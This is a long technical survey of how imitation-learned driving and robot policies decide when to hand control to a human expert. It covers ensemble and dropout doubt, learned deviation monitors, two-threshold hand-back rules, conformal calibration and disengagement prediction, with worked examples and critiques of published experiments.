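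An ensemble is a set of $K$ networks trained separately for the same task from different random starting weights. Training pulls all of them towards the expert's action in the recorded frames. Far from those frames, the data constrain them less, and their outputs depend more on where each network started. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a successor to EnsembleDAgger, writes the mean action and its standard deviation as

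$$\bar a=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar a)^2}$$

The table gives invented steering outputs from five networks in three scenes.

| Scene | Five outputs | Mean | Standard deviation | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bend | 0.08, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| Snow-covered bend | −0.20, −0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.212 | 0.10 |
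| Roadworks | −0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.006 | −0.12 |

On the snow-covered bend, the mean of the five networks' outputs happens to match the expert's action, but their spread is about 20 times as large as on the familiar bend. At the roadworks, the outputs agree with each other but are all wrong.

An ensemble's training and running time grow in proportion to the number of networks, while dropout needs one trained network but several runs per image. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) switched from dropout to ensembles in *EnsembleDAgger* after a small test. They fitted a wavy curve with a single input to eight points and compared each method's uncertainty with that of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Judged by eye, two ensembles of ten networks looked more like the Gaussian process than dropout did, and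 the simpler ensemble needed 300 passes through the data instead of 2,400.

### DropoutDAgger's rule

DropoutDAgger counts how many of the sampled actions fall within a distance $\tau$ of the expert's action $a^*$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{\lVert a_j-a^*\rVert\le\tau\}$$

The bold 1 equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. If $\hat p$ is at least a chosen share $p$, the policy drives, using the mean of the samples. Otherwise the expert drives. If the five outputs in each row of the table are dropout samples, with $\tau=0.05$ and $p=0.6$, then all five are close enough on the familiar bend, so the policy drives. On the snow-covered bend only one is, so $\hat p$ is 0.2 and the expert drives. A rule based only on the mean would let the policy drive on both bends.

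Menda and colleagues tested the rule on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, and on a simulated car that had to leave a 100-metre-wide room through a 20-metre exit. The car's policy received 100 noisy distance measurements, while the expert knew the car's exact position. On HalfCheetah, DropoutDAgger was the only method that let the learner act without lowering the combined score of learner and expert, and it learned about as fast as the others. In the room, SafeDAgger\*, the variant that uses the true deviation to decide who drives, was as safe as DropoutDAgger but learned more slowly. The car test therefore supports the claim that DropoutDAgger speeds up learning, but gives no evidence that using doubt to decide who drives is safer than using deviation.

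### EnsembleDAgger's rule

EnsembleDAgger separates the two conditions. The policy drives only if

$$\lVert\bar a-a^*\rVert^2\le\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma^2\le\chi$$

The first condition is SafeDAgger\*'s limit on deviation, and the second is a limit $\chi$ on doubt.

Menda and colleagues add the limit on doubt because a fixed limit on deviation ignores how close the car is to danger. The monitor cannot measure that distance directly, but a careful expert keeps away from walls and other hazards, so states unlike the expert's data are more likely to be near one. Doubt is therefore a rough proxy for closeness to danger. A policy can also agree with the expert by chance in one unfamiliar frame, as on the snow-covered bend, and steer wildly in the next.

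EnsembleDAgger demonstrates this chance agreement on a simulated pendulum, whose state consists of only an angle and a speed. Both limits were set so that each rule, used alone, let the policy act in the same share of all possible states. The states allowed by the doubt rule lay close to the labelled ones, while those allowed by the deviation rule were scattered across regions, many of them dangerous. Because the motor's strength was limited, even the expert couldn't recover from every state, so an immediate takeover could still come too late.

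A second pendulum experiment in EnsembleDAgger fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated six rounds of learning 30 times. The doubt rule had no failures, but the deviation rule had some at both thresholds tested. However, the deviation rule let the policy act in many times more states, so the doubt rule may have been safer partly because the policy acted less. The HalfCheetah experiment used an ensemble of five and varied both thresholds. For the same loss in the joint score of learner and expert, the doubt rule produced a better policy. Adding the deviation condition always raised the joint score, but it improved the policy itself only slightly, and only at some settings.

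All the rules in these experiments that measure deviation use the expert's real action, so the comparison is with SafeDAgger\*, not with SafeDAgger's trained monitor. Doubt alone therefore beat a perfect deviation monitor, which is a stronger result than beating a trained one. But the experiments don't measure how a trained monitor behaves in unfamiliar states, where its mistakes would matter most.

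DropoutDAgger's rule and the full EnsembleDAgger rule are also limited on the road because both need the expert's action in every frame. Menda and colleagues write that EnsembleDAgger has to query the expert only when doubt is low, but when doubt is high the expert drives, so its action is needed then too. Only the doubt condition can run without an expert. At the roadworks it would let the policy drive, because the variance there is 0.00004, the lowest of the three scenes. The full rule would hand over control, because it also compares the policy's action with the expert's and finds the deviation of 0.0144.

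### HG-DAgger: learning the threshold from a human

EnsembleDAgger doesn't specify how to choose the doubt threshold. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) sets it from the doubt measured when a human driver intervenes. HG stands for "human-gated", because the human decides who drives.

In HG-DAgger, a human watches the car and takes over when they judge that it has entered an unsafe region. This decision follows no formula. In the tests on a real car, the driver took control by turning the steering wheel, steered back to a safe position and returned control by pressing a button. Only frames from these recoveries, during which the driver has uninterrupted control, are added to the training data. The method depends on a person who can spot danger and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues advise against using it where nobody can.

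The policy is an ensemble that outputs steering and speed. Its doubt is

$$d=\lVert\operatorname{diag}(C)\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{steer}}^4+\sigma_{\text{speed}}^4}$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs, and its diagonal holds the two variances. With variances of 0.03 and 0.04, the doubt is 0.05. At every takeover, the system records the doubt at that moment. After $M$ takeovers, the threshold is the average over the last quarter:

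$$\chi=\frac{4}{M}\sum_{i=3M/4+1}^{M}d_i$$

The last quarter of the takeovers comes from later policies, which are most like the finished one. If there were eight takeovers and the doubt at the last two was 0.04 and 0.06, the threshold is their average, 0.05.

Because the alarm threshold is an average of the doubt at takeovers, the doubt at some takeovers falls below it. In this example, the human took over at a doubt of 0.04, when the alarm would have been silent, though it might have sounded a moment later. The calculation also ignores the doubt recorded while the human was content to let the car drive, so it does not limit false alarms.

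### HG-DAgger's driving tests

The policy had to weave between stationary cars without leaving a two-lane road. The cars stood about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy's input was seven numbers rather than camera images. These included the position and heading of the car it was driving and the distance to the nearest car in each lane. Training started with 10,000 labels from ordinary demonstrations and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds.

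Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold by letting the final policy drive from simulated states with doubt below the threshold and from others with doubt above it.

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

Collisions were 12 times as frequent from the high-doubt states, and road departures were 20 times as frequent, which is direct evidence that doubt can predict bad driving. All starts came from a limited range of positions, angles and speeds, to avoid comparing ordinary states with extremely dangerous ones. But that range reached 6 metres to each side, and each lane was 3 metres wide. If position is measured from the line between the lanes, half the range lies off the road, and cars that started there may account for part of the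 difference.

Kelly and colleagues also compared doubt with a map of the road for 40 random arrangements of cars, checking whether low doubt coincided with free road and high doubt with obstacles or ground off the road. The learned threshold was close to the best possible on every measure they used. In an illustrated example, tripling the threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and cutting it to a third marked too much of the road as dangerous.

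They also trained and tested policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. Each policy drove five obstacle courses.

| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The published rates imply about one kilometre of driving for each of the first two policies. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little for firm conclusions, and DAgger and HG-DAgger differ by only one collision and one departure. The table also reflects the effect of training alone, because the doubt threshold never handed over control in these tests. Kelly and colleagues leave that use to future work.

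### When doubt fails

The copies in an ensemble usually share training data, design and inputs, so they can all learn the same wrong rule from the data, as with the white lines at the roadworks. Adding more copies would then only make their agreement look more convincing.

Copies of a policy can all make the same mistake, even in a familiar scene. Suppose the expert passes a parked car on the left half the time, steering −0.3, and on the right half the time, steering 0.3. An output of 0.0 minimises the average squared error, but it steers straight into the car. Every well-trained copy will output a value close to 0.0, so the disagreement is low. Menda and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the expert mostly has one preferred action in each state.

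They also concede that a familiar state is not always safe. If the expert often has to drive through a narrow gap, the gap becomes familiar to the policy but still leaves almost no room for error. Conversely, an unusual road surface can raise the policy's uncertainty even when the policy steers well.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows both kinds of mistake in the MetaDrive driving simulator. When a car ahead suddenly turned right, the expert judged that the learner needed help, but the ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold. The disagreement exceeded the threshold on a bend that a more advanced learner could already handle.

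Their own method, AIM, again predicts deviation from the expert. A network receives the state and the learner's proposed action, and training raises its score where that action differs from the expert's. A second part of the training loss carries high scores back to the frames before the error, so the alarm can come early. Each method had 2,000 steps of expert involvement, after which the learner drove alone.

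| Training method | Drives that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 33% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% |
| HG-DAgger | 61% |
| AIM without the second part of the loss | 57% |
| AIM | 82% |

The expert itself succeeded in 84% of drives. Without the part of the loss that looks ahead, AIM did no better than EnsembleDAgger, so predicting deviation in the current frame does not explain its advantage. The experts were neural networks standing in for people. The success rates measure the trained policy, so they are only indirect evidence about the alarms. The EnsembleDAgger result is also odd, because Cai and colleagues report that its cars covered 54% of the route on average, less than the share of drives that succeeded.

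### Camera images and distribution shift

DropoutDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and HG-DAgger were all tested on inputs of between two and about a hundred numbers. A camera image has thousands, and there is reason to doubt that disagreement works as well there. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes that demonstrations of growing disagreement tend to use simple, low-dimensional data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, disagreement alone was a poor detector of unfamiliar images. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) attributes the change in an ensemble's uncertainty on unfamiliar images to the individual networks, each of which becomes less certain. That uncertainty can be measured because each network outputs a probability for every class. A steering network that outputs a single angle provides no such measure, so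 a monitor can use only the disagreement between networks.

Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that training copies separately may not make them different enough. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tests ensembles on simulated walking robots whose sensor readings suddenly change. Performance collapsed and did not recover when every copy received all the readings, but it returned almost to its earlier level when each copy received a different random part of them and the copies kept learning from their combined output. The experiment measured control and did not score any warnings.

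*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) uses disagreement as a penalty during training, with a threshold set at a high value of the disagreement on the expert's own data. For one of the two types of learner, disagreement often stayed below the threshold, and the penalty almost never applied. The learner could have kept to familiar states, or the copies could have agreed in unfamiliar ones, and the disagreement score would be low in both cases.

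Replacing the ensemble with another measure of uncertainty may change little. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares seven such measures, including dropout and a three-network ensemble, as signals for whether a robot should act or defer. On a set of first-person videos, one of the dropout measures led to the same decision as the simplest single-network measure 98.1% of the time. Its AUROC was only 0.65. Measures tied more directly to distance from the training data look more promising. According to *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), single networks built to be sensitive to that distance have matched or beaten ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs in direct comparisons.

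*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) sampled 128 possible paths for each moment in CARLA, a driving simulator. A simple safety rule that used these samples raised the closed-loop driving score by 1.7%. All 128 paths come from one trained network, despite the word "ensemble" in the title. They can spread widely at a familiar junction where the recorded drivers turned both ways, and they can stay close together on a new kind of road if the network maps it to a familiar one.

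*DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) compares the SafeDAgger, DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger rules for calling the expert. It tests them on five simulated tasks, four with a robot arm or pusher and one on a grid, each with state input and with image input. After 20 extra demonstrations, EnsembleDAgger's policy did better than SafeDAgger's in five of the ten settings, equally well in two and worse in three. Most gaps were small. The exception was wiping a table with image input, where SafeDAgger reached 69.6% success, DropoutDAgger 83.2% and EnsembleDAgger 84.4%.

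## Selective SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and TimelyDAgger: when to call the expert and when to hand back control

SafeDAgger, DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger each use one rule both to call the expert and to hand back control. They recheck it in every frame, so control can flip back and forth when a score fluctuates around the threshold.

Suppose a monitor estimates the squared steering deviation in ten successive frames and uses SafeDAgger's threshold of 0.0025. The table gives the estimates in ten-thousandths, so the threshold becomes 25 in those units.

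| Frame | Estimated deviation | Driver with one threshold (25) | Driver with two thresholds (25 and 12.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | Policy | Policy |
| 2 | 27 | Expert | Expert |
| 3 | 23 | Policy | Expert |
| 4 | 28 | Expert | Expert |
| 5 | 22 | Policy | Expert |
| 6 | 26 | Expert | Expert |
| 7 | 19 | Policy | Expert |
| 8 | 14 | Policy | Expert |
| 9 | 10 | Policy | Expert |
| 10 | 8 | Policy | Policy |

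With one threshold, control switches between the policy and the expert six times in ten frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. That is too fast for a person, although a rule-based expert can cope with it.

### A stricter rule for handing back

LazyDAgger calls the expert when the predicted deviation is above one threshold and hands back control only when the deviation falls below a lower one. In the last column of the table, the lower threshold is 12.5. The expert takes over in frame 2 and drives until the deviation drops to 10 in frame 9. Control changes hands twice instead of six times, but the expert drives for eight frames instead of three. (On a real drive, the expert's steering would also change the later scores.)

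Whether this is a good trade depends on how long a switch takes. *LazyDAgger* defines the expert's burden as

$$B=L\cdot C+D$$

where $C$ is the number of switches, $D$ is the number of actions the expert performs and $L$ is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. The burden in the table is $6L+3$ with one threshold and $2L+8$ with two. Two thresholds are better if a switch takes longer than 1.25 frames, or about 0.04 seconds, as it would for any human driver.

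LazyDAgger also uses the true deviation, which is available while the expert drives, to decide when to hand back control, and uses the monitor's estimate only to decide when to call the expert. If the true deviation in frame 3 were 40, SafeDAgger would still hand back control because the estimate is 23, but LazyDAgger would let the expert keep driving. During training, LazyDAgger adds random noise to the expert's actions so that the recordings cover more states.

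None of LazyDAgger's original experiments involved driving. On three simulated walking and running robots, it made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. Its rule for handing back control may not explain the whole reduction, because its threshold for calling the expert was also tuned. On one robot, LazyDAgger's total burden was lower no matter how short a switch was. On the other two, it was lower only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions on one and 7.6 on the other.

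A test with a real robot arm that smoothed and folded fabric gives a cleaner comparison. Both methods used the same criterion to call the human, no noise was added, and LazyDAgger's two thresholds were equal. In ten trials each, LazyDAgger succeeded eight times with 21 switches in total, while SafeDAgger succeeded twice with 53. The human performed 43 actions with LazyDAgger and 34 with SafeDAgger. The improvement therefore came from checking the true deviation before handing back control, not from a stricter threshold. In both of LazyDAgger's failed trials, the monitor did not call the human despite a large true deviation, an error that no rule for handing back control can fix.

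The method also assumes that the robot can pause while control switches between the policy and the expert, which an arm folding fabric can do but a car moving at 50 miles an hour can't.

Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, tested a simplified LazyDAgger in a car-racing game that used the true deviation both to call the expert and to hand back control. Their own method, RND-DAgger, calls the expert when a novelty score, which measures how much a state differs from the training data, exceeds a threshold. It hands back control only after the score has stayed below the threshold for a set number of frames.

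| Method | Laps completed | Times the expert took over |
|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger, simplified | 93.9% | 3,437 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 95.2% | 2,785 |
| RND-DAgger | 94.4% | 368 |

Two thresholds therefore don't guarantee few switches. Biré and colleagues argue that deviation is a noisy signal when an expert may choose different actions in the same state. The game's controls may also have contributed, because the car had only four commands (forward, backward, left and right) and the deviation could have jumped straight across the gap between the thresholds. On a simulated running robot with continuous controls, LazyDAgger called the expert less often than RND-DAgger did (312 times versus 708).

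AIM, which Cai and colleagues tested in simulated driving, also hands back control when the true difference between the expert's and the policy's actions is small enough. They report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. But AIM's rule for calling the expert differs from ThriftyDAgger's too, so we can't tell from this result how much the rule for handing back control contributed.

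### Selective SafeDAgger: asking about the worst errors

Selective SafeDAgger keeps the single threshold but calls the expert for only some alarms. In *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues (2020) trained a monitor to sort driving into one safe class and six unsafe ones: left turns, right turns and straights, each at low or high speed. The speed boundary is 10 metres a second in turns and 13.75 on straights.

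Driving counts as unsafe if the distance between the policy's action and the expert's exceeds 0.5, which Bicer and colleagues equate with 0.25 degrees of steering and 1 metre a second of speed. This label includes speed, unlike SafeDAgger's. However, the rule-based expert slows down only for bends, so the monitor still can't learn about a slower car ahead from this label.

Before each round, a "coefficient of weakness" ranks the unsafe classes:

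$$c_i=\frac{n_i}{N_i}\,\mu_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of samples in class $i$, $\mu_i$ is their average distance from the expert's action, and $n_i$ is the number of samples within one standard deviation of that average. If the average is 0.9 and 80 of 100 samples are within one standard deviation of it, the coefficient is 0.72. The expert takes over in the two classes with the highest coefficients. In other unsafe classes, the policy keeps driving if the average distance is below 1.

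Bicer and colleagues tested Selective SafeDAgger in Microsoft's AirSim simulator, starting with 2,800 images and running ten rounds. Selective SafeDAgger and SafeDAgger each used 320 expert labels per round, but Selective SafeDAgger had a smaller error after the same 3,200 labels, measured as the average distance from the expert on three unseen tracks.

| Test track | SafeDAgger | Selective SafeDAgger | Reduction |
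|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.479 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.499 | 0.330 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.325 | 10% |

About nine in ten of the selected labels came from high-speed turns. Low-speed right turns got a low coefficient in every round, which Bicer and colleagues attribute to their rarity on the training track. This is a weakness of the ranking, because rare manoeuvres can still be unsafe.

Safety is also hard to judge from these results. Bicer and colleagues report distances from the expert, but not crashes or completed laps. As published, the expert's steering formula depends only on how the road bends just ahead, not on how far the car is from the middle, so a car drifting off a straight road would match this expert by keeping the wheel straight.

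### TimelyDAgger: the best moment to call

An expert who takes over too early spends time demonstrating things the policy can already do, while a recording that starts too late may lack the action that would have prevented the mistake. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of takeover timing on a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer and handle an object in an unfamiliar position. With the same number of expert actions, the retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80.

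The policies in TimelyDAgger are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The monitor reads the internal representation that passes from the vision-language part to the part that generates actions. It measures how much of this representation cannot be reconstructed from the main patterns in the training data, and calls the expert if this amount exceeds a threshold. The expert then finishes the task, so there is no rule for handing back control.

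The expert's first actions after a takeover help to correct the threshold. If the expert reverses the arm's last movement, the call probably came too late, and the threshold falls. If there is no such reversal and the policy would have acted almost as the expert did, the call probably came too early, and the threshold rises. After takeover $i$, the new threshold is

$$\gamma_{i+1}=\gamma_i e^{-\beta y_i}$$

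where $y_i$ is 1 for a late call, −1 for an early call and 0 if neither sign is present, and $\beta$ sets the size of the step. With a threshold of 10 and $\beta=0.1$, a late call lowers the threshold to 9.05 and an early one raises it to 11.05.

Zhao and colleagues tested 15 combinations of task and model in simulation. TimelyDAgger produced the best policy in 13, but the comparison did not include SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger. It also produced the best policy on a real robot arm that plugged in a cable, though that evidence is weaker because the paper reports selected sequences of 30 trials.

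All of these results come from robot arms, and the best moment to call the expert for learning may not be the safest one for a car. TimelyDAgger detects that its threshold is too high when an expert has to undo a mistake. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a road such a late takeover could result in a crash.

### AutoIntervene: separate thresholds from held-out demonstrations

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) sets separate thresholds for calling a human and for handing back control. Tang and Zhi tested it on a real two-armed robot, not a car. The policy plans its next 100 actions at once. The monitor searches the training recordings for moments that look similar in every camera view, then compares the planned movement with the movements recorded there. It rejects the plan if the scene is too unfamiliar or the movement is too different.

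The thresholds come from six successful demonstrations kept out of training. While the policy is in control, the monitor rejects a plan if its visual similarity is below the 5th percentile of the held-out scores or its movement difference is above the 95th. While the human is in control, the policy keeps planning in the background. It regains control only when similarity reaches the 30th percentile and the difference is no higher than the 70th.

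Control switches in either direction only after two consecutive decisions, so an isolated rejection doesn't trigger a switch. The initial demonstrations lasted about 33 seconds on average, or roughly 160 checks at five per second. In a successful run of that length, a 5% cutoff on similarity alone would reject about eight plans.

Tang and Zhi compared monitors on a box-opening task for a robot. They tested each monitor on ten normal runs and ten runs in which the box was moved 5 centimetres, causing the grasp to fail. A hand-back was correct if it came after the human had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid.

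| Monitor | Failures with a timely call | Correct hand-backs after a timely call | Normal runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, short wait before handing back | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, long wait before handing back | 80% | 75% | 90% |

LazyDAgger never handed back control because the human's actions stayed too different from the policy's during the recovery. The true difference between their actions is an exact measure, but it only helps decide when to hand back control if the policy and the human would do the same thing. The perfect score comes from few runs of one task, and a monitor that catches 75% of such failures would still have about a 6% chance of catching ten in a row. Tang and Zhi also had to adapt the rival methods to their robot.

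Two rounds of retraining on data from the takeovers raised the average success rate across seven tasks from 31% to 80%, compared with 69% when a human decided when to switch. The human was in control for an average of 123 seconds per task with AutoIntervene and 180 seconds with manual switching.

### Calibrating an alarm by conformal prediction

AutoIntervene computes its percentiles from successful demonstrations, with no guarantee that they hold for new runs. A threshold set this way can limit false alarms but not misses. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can limit either using only the ranks of held-out scores.

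To limit misses, engineers collect $n$ failures that were not used to train the monitor and sort their danger scores from lowest to highest. They set the threshold at the $k$th lowest score, so that any score at or above it raises an alarm. If a new failure is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks. The monitor misses it only if it is among the $k$ lowest, so

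$$P(\text{miss})\le\frac{k}{n+1}$$

Suppose there are 39 held-out failures and the lowest scores are 0.31, 0.38 and 0.44. For a miss rate of at most 5%, $k$ can be 2, because 2/40 is 5%, so the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.38. With fewer than 19 failures, even the lowest score would not guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, and the monitor would have to raise an alarm every time.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied a slightly more cautious version to recordings of real driving. The system predicted the paths of nearby road users and warned if one was likely to come too close. With 50 to 70 dangerous examples from the nuScenes dataset, the miss rate stayed within the bound and the false-positive rate was well below 1%. This was an open-loop test of a warning system for drivers, so it doesn't show how well the method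 works for a monitor of a learned policy.

The bound on the miss rate holds however bad the score is, but with a bad score the monitor raises too many false alarms to be useful. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers in a robot-grasping test, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the alarm went off in 90 to 95% of safe cases.

Exchangeability is difficult to achieve in driving. Successive frames of one near-crash are nearly identical, so they cannot be counted as separate cases. Luo and colleagues therefore took only one path from each recorded scene. The guarantee also holds only on average, and misses can cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters less to a driver who may face one collision in a lifetime than to a company with a large fleet.

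Retraining the policy also breaks the assumption, because the new policy reaches different states. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge this for their own conformal threshold, which selects states for an expert to label in simulated control tasks. On a robot-arm task, they set the threshold so that the expert would nominally label 93% of states. The expert actually provided 28% as many labels as DAgger used, because the policy and its data changed while the threshold stayed fixed. Needing fewer labels was an advantage there, but an equally large change in a safety monitor's miss rate could be dangerous.

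A new kind of road has the same effect. Suppose the threshold is 0.38 and a fifth of the failures on a new route happen at roadworks like those described earlier, where the monitor gives scores near 0.05. The monitor misses all of these and 5% of the rest, so the overall miss rate is 24%. Recalibrating with failures from the new route would bring the miss rate back to 5%, but it would lower the threshold to about 0.05 and cause far more false alarms.

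## Predicting disagreement and disengagement on real roads

Most of the driving monitors described so far monitored policies in simulators, where a rule-based expert can supply an action in every frame. On a real road, researchers know the expert's action only where a human was driving, so Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained the monitor in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* on recordings of people driving in Switzerland. Kuhn's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), instead used test drives in which prototype BMWs drove themselves until the car or its safety driver ended the automated driving.

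### Labels from human driving

Hecker and colleagues' primary policy outputs a speed and a steering wheel angle four times a second. It receives four frames from a front camera, a quarter of a second apart, along with the car's recent speeds and steering angles. If $A_t$ and $S_t$ are the human's steering angle and speed at step $t$, and $\bar A_t$ and $\bar S_t$ are the policy's, the policy fails at that step when

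$$|A_t-\bar A_t|\ge T_a\quad\text{or}\quad|S_t-\bar S_t|\ge T_s$$

A scene is hazardous if the policy fails at any step from $t$ to $t+8$, which covers the next two seconds. A correct alarm can therefore come up to two seconds before the disagreement, or only as it happens.

Hecker and colleagues tried three pairs of thresholds for steering and speed: 5 degrees and 2 km/h, 7 degrees and 3 km/h, and 10 degrees and 5 km/h. If the human steers at 12 degrees and the policy chooses 20 at the same speed, the 8-degree difference makes the scene hazardous under the two stricter pairs and safe under the loosest. The policy's average errors were 3.66 degrees and about 0.5 km/h, so the strictest steering threshold is not far above the average steering error.

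The monitor has the same design as the policy, except that its last layers output "safe" or "hazardous". Hecker and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each pair of thresholds.

### Why the data are split in three

The dataset contains about 150,000 short sequences, which Hecker and colleagues divided into three equal sets. They trained the policy on the first set and the monitor on the second, and tested both on the third.

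The monitor needs its own training set because, as with SafeDAgger, it would otherwise underestimate the policy's errors. Suppose the policy's error exceeds the threshold in 3% of its training scenes but in 20% of new ones. A monitor trained on the policy's training scenes would underestimate the frequency of hazardous scenes almost sevenfold. Some labels would also be misleading, because a difficult junction that the policy had memorised would be labelled "safe".

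The drawback is that the policy gets only a third of the data. Kuhn discusses the same choice for a network that labels every pixel of an image, and argues that reusing the training data can still work. If a network still gets an image wrong after seeing it many times, it will probably make the same mistake on similar new images. A monitor trained on reused data could therefore learn to predict these persistent errors, but it would still miss errors that appear only on new data.

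Hecker and colleagues don't say how they drew the three sets or whether they kept each drive in one set. Sequences recorded a moment apart look almost the same, so if they ended up in different sets, the monitor could do well on a test scene by memorizing a nearly identical one from training. The policy's errors on the second and third sets would also be too small, for the same reason. Even if the sets were split by drive, all three would contain Swiss roads recorded in the same way, so the test provides little evidence about distribution shift.

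### What the gains measure

To test the monitor, Hecker and colleagues ranked the test scenes by predicted risk and gave the riskiest ones to the human. This removes any disagreement in those scenes, because the human's recorded driving is the standard. They compared the monitor with two baselines, which called the human either at regular intervals or where dropout sampling showed the most uncertainty. The monitor removed clearly more failures than either baseline. The table gives its gain over regular alarms.

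| Share of manual driving | 5° and 2 km/h | 7° and 3 km/h | 10° and 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 23.1% | 52.5% |
| 25% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 153.7% |
| 40% | 34.9% | 116.2% | 349.9% |

Hecker and colleagues call these figures gains in safety but give no formula. They can't be increases in the number of failures removed. With 40% manual driving, regular alarms remove about 40% of failures, and a further 349.9% of that number would bring the total to 180%. The figures do make sense as a comparison of the failures that remain:

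$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{failures left with regular alarms}}{\text{failures left with the monitor}}-1$$

With 10% manual driving, regular alarms leave about 90% of failures. On this reading, a gain of 52.5% means the monitor leaves 90/1.525, or 59%, of failures and so removes 41%. Under the two stricter definitions, it removes 27% and 16%.

Hecker and colleagues suggest that the strictest definition gives the smallest gain because noise in the recorded steering and speed affects it more. The number of hazardous scenes probably matters too. If half of all scenes were hazardous, even a perfect monitor could remove only a fifth of the failures with 10% manual driving, for a gain of 12.5%. A gain of 6.9% would then be more than half of the maximum. We therefore can't tell from the three columns which definition the monitor predicts best.

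The comparison with dropout also favours the trained monitor. Dropout sampling is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the test scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes. The monitor's training data also included thousands of examples of the exact event it was tested on.

### Disagreement without danger

Hecker and colleagues' test was open-loop, and at every step the policy received the human's recent speeds and steering angles. Such a test can hide a dangerous mistake. Suppose the human brakes firmly for a pedestrian, slowing by 3.6 km/h every quarter of a second, while the policy repeats the last recorded speed. Its predicted speed is never more than 3.6 km/h too high, so the scene counts as safe under the loosest definition. But if the same policy had been controlling the car, it would not have slowed down at all.

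The opposite mistake was common at intersections, where the policy was more likely to fail. Hecker and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy not knowing the destination. If the human turns right and the policy would have gone straight, the steering angles differ widely although both choices may be safe. The same researchers found in *End-to-End Learning of Driving Models with Surround-View Cameras and Route Planners* (2018) that giving a policy the planned route significantly improves its predictions, especially for steering. Many of these "hazards" would probably disappear if the policy had a route.

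Part of a monitor's gain can therefore come from recognising junctions and handing control to the human there. The policy also failed in sharp bends, congested traffic and streets with many pedestrians, where disagreement is more likely to indicate danger. Hecker and colleagues do not report separate gains for these situations, so we don't know how much of the improvement involves real risk.

### Disengagements in BMW test drives

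Kuhn's monitors predict disengagements, the moments when automated driving ends and a human takes control. The car triggers an automatic disengagement when it violates one of its safety requirements, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles. A safety driver triggers a manual one when they judge the situation too dangerous or complex.

Kuhn and colleagues first tried this in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), using three months of BMW test drives. The monitor is "introspective" because it learns from the system's own past failures, and "black box" because it needs no knowledge of how the driving software works. That software need not have learned by imitation. In *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues added the car's planned paths. The figures below come from the thesis, which tests these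 approaches on a larger dataset.

Six months of drives on city roads and highways around Munich produced 2,549 disengagements. Kuhn labelled the ten seconds before each one as failure and an equal number of randomly chosen ten-second stretches of uninterrupted driving as success. A monitor takes three seconds of data as input and outputs a probability of failure ten times a second. It averages its outputs over the last three seconds to suppress brief outliers.

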